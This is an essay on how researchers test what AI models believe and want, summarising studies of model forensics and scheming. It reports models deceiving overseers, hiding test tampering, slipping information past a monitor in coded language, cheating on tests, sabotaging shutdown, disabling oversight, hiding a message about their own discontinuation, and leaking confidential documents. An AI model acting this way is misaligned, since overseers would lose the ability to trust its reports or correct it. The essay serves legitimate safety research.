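Describing what a model believed is least useful when its answers vary with details that shouldn't matter. If the model approves honey for babies in 11 of 20 neutral conversations and its answer changes with word order, neither "it believed honey was safe" nor "it knew honey was dangerous" will predict the next reply. The grocer would do better to report the rate and have the assistant refer anyone who asks about feeding babies to a page that a doctor has checked.

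## Explaining an output by what the model was trying to do

It was fairly easy to test what the grocer's assistant believed, because its hidden instructions stated its goal of making sales. Often nobody has stated the goal. Suppose an agent tidying a database overnight deletes the log of its own commands, and the operator wants to know what it was trying to do.

The agent's deletion of the log fits at least three explanations. The agent may have wanted to finish sooner and believed that writing to the log slowed it down. It may have wanted no record of its actions and believed that the log was the only one. Or it may have wanted a tidy folder and mistaken the log for a leftover from an earlier job.

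The operator can tell them apart by rerunning the task and changing one of the agent's beliefs at a time. For example, the operator can tell the agent in one run that logging takes no time, and in another that the system keeps a copy of the log elsewhere.

| What the agent wanted | If logging takes no time | If a copy exists elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| To finish sooner | Leaves the log | Deletes the log |
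| To leave no record | Deletes the log | Leaves the log, or looks for the copy |
| To tidy the folder | Deletes the log | Deletes the log |

These predictions hold only if each note changes a single belief. A note that mentions a copy might also suggest that someone values the log, and then even an agent in a hurry might leave it alone. It would be safer for the note to say that the system copies every log, so nobody needs the local file. An agent may also disbelieve a note. If it still deletes the log after reading that logging takes no time, the operator could keep the first explanation by supposing that the agent doubted the note. And if the agent had two motives, each strong enough to make it delete the log, neither note alone would stop the deletions, just as removing one cause at a time didn't save the folder in the earlier example.

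Even when the kind of goal is clear, its strength may not be. In a simple model, the agent deletes the log when

p × v > c,

where p is the probability it gives to the log slowing it down, v is how much it values the time saved, and c is the cost of deleting the file. An agent with p = 0.9 and v = 2 has a product of 1.8. So does one with p = 0.2 and v = 9, so the two behave alike whatever the cost. Now convince both that the log definitely slows them down, which makes p equal to 1, and raise the cost to 5, for example by requiring a long form. The first agent leaves the log, because 2 is less than 5. The second deletes it, because 9 is more.

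An experiment on cheating shows how easy it is to misread the result of such a change. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave models coding tasks in which one test contradicted the specification, so a model could pass every test only by violating the specification. Some runs included a "guardian cue", named after the criminology term for someone whose presence discourages an offence. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 cheated in 57 of 60 runs without the cue and 26 of 60 with it.

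In 70 of its 83 cheating runs, Kimi explained the conflict and asked the team to correct the test, which counts against the apparent explanation that it didn't want to get caught. The cue may instead have made the rule more prominent, or suggested that someone was available to settle the matter. Gemini 3.6 Flash, from Google, cheated in all 120 runs, with or without the cue. The models' stated willingness to take shortcuts was unrelated to how often they cheated, so asking them in advance wouldn't have helped predict their cheating.

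### Why a dog is easier to read than a model

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing any two allows a reasonable guess at the third. With animals, we usually know the desires, because feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations. So when a dog creeps towards an unattended plate, we can infer what it believes about the plate.

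We often know only what a language model did. Saying that every model wants to reduce its training loss, the measure of error that training minimises, may not tell us what this one was trying to do. Smith and colleagues compare this to saying that every animal wants to spread its genes. That might explain where an animal's drives came from, but the dog isn't thinking about its genes when it sees the plate.

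A model's beliefs also shift with the prompt far more than an animal's do. If an investigator tells the agent that logging takes no time, the agent may believe it, or may treat the sentence as part of a fictional scene and play along. Beliefs are also hard to infer in ordinary conversation because a model's only actions are its words. A person who says a safe is empty and then opens it to take out the money has shown what they believed, but when a chatbot contradicts itself, it isn't obvious which statement is sincere. Agents are easier to study in this respect because they can take actions, such as deleting a log, that conflict with what they say about them.

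Even with animals, an apparent plan may be a habit. A dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then runs out to play, may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is plainly sceptical. If it carries on whining, the behaviour is probably a habit.

Researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which then made the decision. Training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It might have been planning to get the information past the monitor, or it might have acquired a reflex to write harshly about some applicants. To distinguish the two, an investigator could tell the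 model that the monitor was off. A model that had been planning could then state the nationality directly, while one acting on reflex would still use the harsh language.

Some questions about beliefs and goals may have no answer. Someone who says they left their keycard at home may have no definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. Likewise, if "wanted to finish sooner" and "wanted to use less computing time" lead to the same behaviour in every situation the operator cares about, there may be no fact about which goal the agent had, and the operator doesn't need to choose between them.

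One large advantage of studying models rather than dogs is that an investigator can rerun a model from the same point hundreds of times, change one sentence in its input, and count how often each output occurs.

### Investigating a motive in two steps

OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the research organisation METR. They wrote that it "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that graded the agents' test, rather than by stealing the answers. One of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" on Planned Obsolescence. Which danger it is a warning of depends partly on whether the report is right about the agents' motive.

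Model forensics is a small new field that investigates why a model took a worrying action. Singh, Kroiz, Rajamanoharan and Nanda set out a method for it in *Model Incrimination* (2026). The investigator first reads the chain of thought, which may be unfaithful but at this stage is only a source of ideas about possible motives. The investigator then tests those ideas, mainly by changing the model's situation. Nobody can look up the true motive afterwards, so the researchers rely on agreement among independent experiments.

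The researchers practised on six situations in which models do something concerning. In one, they concluded that Kimi K2 Thinking takes shortcuts because it tends to prefer whatever requires less effort. They found no good evidence that the model thought it was going against the user's wishes, but they admit their tests might have missed this.

Aditya Singh and Gerson Kroiz applied the same approach to a case of whistleblowing by Kimi K2.5. The model's task was to improve an email asking investors to fund a company in Myanmar. Among the company's documents, it found a legal review showing that the main client was using the product for mass surveillance of ethnic minorities. Kimi added a warning to the email in 65% of runs. It never did so when the researchers replaced the surveillance with something harmless, so the surveillance triggered the warnings.

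Kimi's reasoning mentioned human rights, the law, the investors' interests and how rarely people checked the automated workflow. The researchers tested each of these by changing the documents or instructions.

| Change | Runs with a warning |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| The product tracks vehicles, not people | 35% |
| No mention of an automated workflow with little review | 51% |
| The review says investors face no financial risk | 54% |
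| The review says the operations are lawful | 56% |
| Disclosure would cause the company significant damage | 64% |
| Several motives removed together | about 3% |

Ethical concern about surveillance therefore seems to have been the largest influence, though not the only one. Protecting the company apparently played little or no part, since Kimi was about as likely to warn investors when the warning would hurt the company.

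The influence of the company's location became visible only after the researchers had removed other influences. When they first moved the company from Myanmar to Sweden, the rate fell from 65% to 59%, which could easily be chance. After they had removed several other motives and a hint that the company was misleading investors, the same move lowered the rate from 19% to 3%.

Singh and Kroiz acknowledge that it is harder to be sure what each change removed. To check the switch to vehicles, they had Kimi justify its edits to the email. After the switch, its justifications no longer mentioned human rights, and the share that gave any ethical reason fell from 84% to 26%. That suggests the change removed most of the ethical concern. But tracking vehicles is also less likely to cause a scandal or a lawsuit than tracking a persecuted minority, so other motives may explain some of the fall from 65%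 to 35%.

### What the choice of recipient shows

Singh and Kroiz then kept the surveillance content the same and changed who would receive the email. Kimi included a warning in 88% of emails to the company's board, 65% to new investors and 56% to a company planning to buy it. The rate was 29% for a reporter, 23% for a regulator, 16% for an internal newsletter and 11% for the company's landlords.

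They infer that Kimi warned people in order to protect those with money at stake. They argue that if it had simply objected to the surveillance, it would have warned everyone at more similar rates, and that if it had been trying to hold the company to account, it would have told the reporter and the regulator more often.

The results show that the recipient matters, but not why. A person horrified by the surveillance would be unlikely to write to the landlords, who can do little about it. They might well start with the board, which can cancel the contract, and Kimi's rate was highest when the recipient was the board.

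The reporter and regulator cases are harder to reconcile with an ethical motive alone, but a model that also had some respect for confidentiality could produce much the same ranking. The choice of recipient affects the harm a warning does as well as the good. The legal review was an internal document meant for executives. Telling the board about it breaks no confidence, and people about to invest have some claim to know, but telling a reporter is a leak.

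Other results also count against protecting investors as the main motive. Assuring Kimi that investors faced no financial risk lowered the rate by only 11 points, while the switch to vehicles lowered it by 30. When the researchers followed up on 70 runs in which Kimi had warned investors and asked why, it did choose protecting the recipient over holding the company to account every time. But this is a self-explanation, and the only other option was "other", so Kimi couldn't directly answer that the surveillance was wrong. When it had to rank a longer list of motives, it most often put human rights first.

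A further experiment could separate the effect of confidentiality from that of concern for the recipient's money by adding a line saying that the company had cleared the legal review for release to the press. If the rate for the reporter then rose to near 65%, confidentiality had been keeping it down. If it stayed at 29%, the researchers' reading would be much more plausible.

### Consistency with an earlier copy

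In the researchers' other main case, DeepSeek R1 took an easy mathematics test and found a message in a file of notes from an earlier copy of itself. The earlier copy had made the questions easy so that nobody could accurately assess the models for use in autonomous weapons. R1 then had to say whether it had noticed anything suspicious, and in 46.9% of runs it answered that it had noticed nothing.

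When R1 hid the tampering, its reasoning was often that it was the same model that had written the note and so ought to act consistently with it, rather than that it opposed the weapons. Singh and Kroiz therefore tried attributing the tampering to a whistleblowing developer instead. R1's rate fell to 7.4%, about a sixth of what it had been, while other models' rates fell by at most half.

They also ruled out two simpler explanations. R1 seems to have realised that the question covered the notes, because when the earlier copy said it had tampered with the test for fun, R1 concealed this in only 1 of 86 runs. R1 also doesn't seem to have trusted a note from itself more than one from a developer, since it expressed doubt about the two at similar rates, 12.2% and 16.6%.

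Finally, they resampled R1's reasoning until the sentences about the earlier copy's identity were gone, much as Macar and colleagues did with sentences about self-preservation. Concealment fell from 46.9% to 33.0%. So those sentences influenced the answer, but removing them had only about a third of the effect of changing the author. The motive may also have influenced the answer without appearing in the text, or changing the author may have changed something else. In some runs, R1 wrote that the earlier copy had answered "no" and that it would do the same. A developer who never took the test leaves no such answer to copy. Testing R1 with a note from a different model that had also answered "no" would show whether R1 was matching its own earlier answer or copying any earlier answer it saw.

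### The case against "scheming"

Earlier researchers had often inferred a motive from a striking transcript with far less testing than this. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compared studies of scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developers didn't intend.

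A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Many people took this as a new phrase, though she might have been signing about the water and then about the bird. The psychologist Herb Terrace initially hoped that his own chimpanzee, Nim, would learn to talk. He recorded every session, counted the signs, and found that trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange, and he might just have been making signs until food arrived.

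Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in research on scheming. They say researchers rely on anecdotes, lack control conditions, have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describe results in language that presupposes a mind. In one study they discuss, the prompt told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs". The model then learned that its developers had a different goal, and it sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism. It did pursue a goal its developers didn't share, but both the goal and its priority came from the prompt. Summerfield and colleagues think the evidence was too weak for strong claims either way about whether models can scheme.

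A year later, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) made the criticism more specific in *Position*, arguing that the same behaviour can come from following ambiguous instructions, playing a role, a trained habit of finishing the task, or a real goal. In a well-known experiment, models solving mathematics problems sabotaged a mechanism that would have shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. A later investigation found that much of the sabotage came from unclear instructions and the incentive to finish the problems.

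Gupta and colleagues also ran their own experiments on emergent misalignment, the wider misbehaviour that training on insecure code produced. They scored the same set of responses with different judge models and slightly different cut-offs, and the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but unpopular opinions about aesthetics, and 5.88% of its coherent responses counted as misaligned. A rate of 5% after training on insecure code would therefore be weak evidence that the code had taught the model malice.

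They ask researchers to match their evidence to their claim, so that a claim about what a model does needs less support than a claim about what inside it caused the behaviour. This seems right, but it applies to innocent explanations too. Saying that a model was confused or playing a role is also a claim about what it believed or was trying to do. Confusion is the less alarming of the two explanations of the shutdown experiment, but it is convincing because the investigators tested it.

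### Whether a goal predicts the rest of a run

In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) defend ordinary words for goals against both critiques. They argue that if we infer an agent's goal from the first half of a run, we can forecast the second half far better than we could without assuming that goal. They say this usually holds in their experiments, and they make no claim about the agent's mental states.

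Their experiments simulate an office in which AI agents divide up work on behalf of employees. Private messages reveal that Alice and Carol both want to avoid working with Bob, who has harassed them. One of them has to work with him, and their agents have instructions to keep private matters private. Of 140 agents built on models with public weights, 135 tried to get the task without Bob. Alice is badly prepared for that task, but 107 of the 135 agents made false or misleading claims about why they wanted it, such as that it suited their employee well.

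The goal of avoiding Bob seems to predict behaviour that a simple habit would not. When other agents proposed a coin flip to break a deadlock, Alice's and Carol's agents usually refused on procedural grounds. In one of the two runs where someone did flip the coin, the losing agent kept its claim. None of those agents' earlier actions involved a coin, but the refusals make sense if they were trying to avoid Bob.

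Taraz and colleagues also tested the effect of the goal by removing it. In their scenario, a colleague of Alice's asks whether she is free at four o'clock, and Bob then proposes a meeting at that time. When Alice wanted to avoid Bob, GPT-5.6 Sol's agent accepted the colleague's request and used it as an excuse in 8 of 10 runs. When she didn't want to avoid him, agents usually asked the colleague to move to another time.

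This is good evidence for the goal, but they report no test of the forecasting claim. One could give people the first half of each run, have them predict specific actions in the second half, and compare their accuracy with that of a rule that the agent will repeat whatever it has been doing. The goal would belong in the explanation if people who relied on it predicted more accurately than the rule.

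Repetition alone is limited evidence that a model is cheating deliberately, because the model may be copying its first trick from the text it reads, as R1 perhaps copied its predecessor's answer. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) studies models that cheat at games and reports that once a model has cheated, it almost always cheats again in the same run. It cites this as evidence of deliberate cheating, since chance is unlikely to produce the same trick repeatedly. To test whether the model is copying instead, an investigator could delete the first trick from the transcript, keep the state of the game, and see whether the model cheats again.

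Evidence for one goal may also leave another in doubt. In the office experiment, the agents were fairly clearly trying to avoid Bob, but it is less clear that they were trying to deceive anyone. Twenty agents acknowledged in their reasoning that a claim was false before making it. Eighteen of these argued themselves out of this doubt before posting, and 12 ended up treating the claim as true.

### Measuring pursuit of a known goal

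In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the model a goal so that they didn't have to identify one. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, move one step at a time through a grid with walls towards a goal square. They could calculate the best moves and see how closely the model followed them.

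On average, 97.3% of the model's moves were optimal on grids seven squares wide, but only 78.7% were on grids 15 squares wide. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on one familiar layout. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

The model also tended to pick up useless keys. With the door gone, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Saying that the model was trying to reach the goal square therefore explains most of its moves, but not the ones towards useless keys. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

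A wrong move can mean that the model wasn't pursuing the goal, or that it was mistaken about the grid. To tell these apart, the researchers trained a probe to read a map of the grid from the model's activations. The decoded maps were blurry and often off by a square or two. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded one, which suggests that many mistakes came from a poor map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. But the 57.9% needs to be compared with a baseline, because a random move would also be right on the decoded map some of the time.

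The model also may not have used these maps. Altering a single layer's activations at the positions the probe had read didn't change the model's moves. Only altering every layer at once had an effect, and only at certain other positions. The map might be spread across the network, or the probe might have read information that the model didn't use to choose its moves.

### Measuring what makes bad behaviour more likely

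*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, returns to cases in which nobody has told the model to misbehave. The researchers wrote 11 scenarios that gave a model the chance to do something its operators wouldn't want. In one, an assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages can hide one that recommends discontinuing the assistant. The researchers call such behaviour "unsanctioned" rather than "misaligned", because "misaligned" suggests that the model has different values from people, and their observations often allow other explanations.

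They varied 12 features of each scenario at random and collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 models. Six were strategic, meaning they should matter to a system pursuing goals of its own. These included a threat to replace the model, a conflict between its goals and those of the humans, and signs that people would review its actions. The other six included the date, irrelevant filler text, and instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour or to act independently.

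For each model, they estimated the effect of every feature with the formula

odds of unsanctioned behaviour = exp(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂),

where b sets the starting rate and each c is the effect of one feature. Every feature therefore multiplies the odds by a fixed amount. If a model hides the message in 4% of runs, the odds are 1 to 24. A feature that multiplies them by 1.5 makes them 1 to 16, or about 6%. The same feature would raise a rate of 50% to 60%.

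When a behaviour is rare, researchers can easily overestimate how much a threat contributes to it. If they adjust a scenario that includes the threat until the model misbehaves, then remove the threat, some of the drop in misbehaviour would have happened anyway, because they picked a version that suited the threat or got a lucky result. To avoid this error, Järviniemi and colleagues adjusted their scenarios using random mixtures of features and random models.

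Strategic and non-strategic features mattered about equally. The UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, puts the strategic share at around 30% to 70% for many of the models. Giving the model an explicit goal and creating a conflict with the humans' goals each multiplied the odds by roughly 1.5. More capable models were not more strategic overall, though there was some evidence that they responded more to goal conflict.

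An even split depends on which 12 features the researchers chose, as the institute acknowledges, so each feature's effect is more informative. But these effects don't always separate a model's own goals from obedience. A model whose instructions say that its goal is global coordination might hide a message because it wants global coordination, or because it takes that instruction as an order. The main formula has no terms for combinations of features. If either of two features were enough to cause the behaviour, as in the folder example, the formula would give two moderate effects without showing that one feature could replace the other.

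The summary goes further than the paper's cautious wording would suggest, saying that the results support the view that earlier cases of bad behaviour were partly "genuine misalignment in these situations". But it also says that nobody knows why goal conflict has its effect. Models might be pursuing their own goals against people, or the conflict might just draw attention to the chance to delete something. One way to test this would be to point out that chance in a scenario without conflict. If models hid the message just as often, the conflict wouldn't be needed to explain why they did it.
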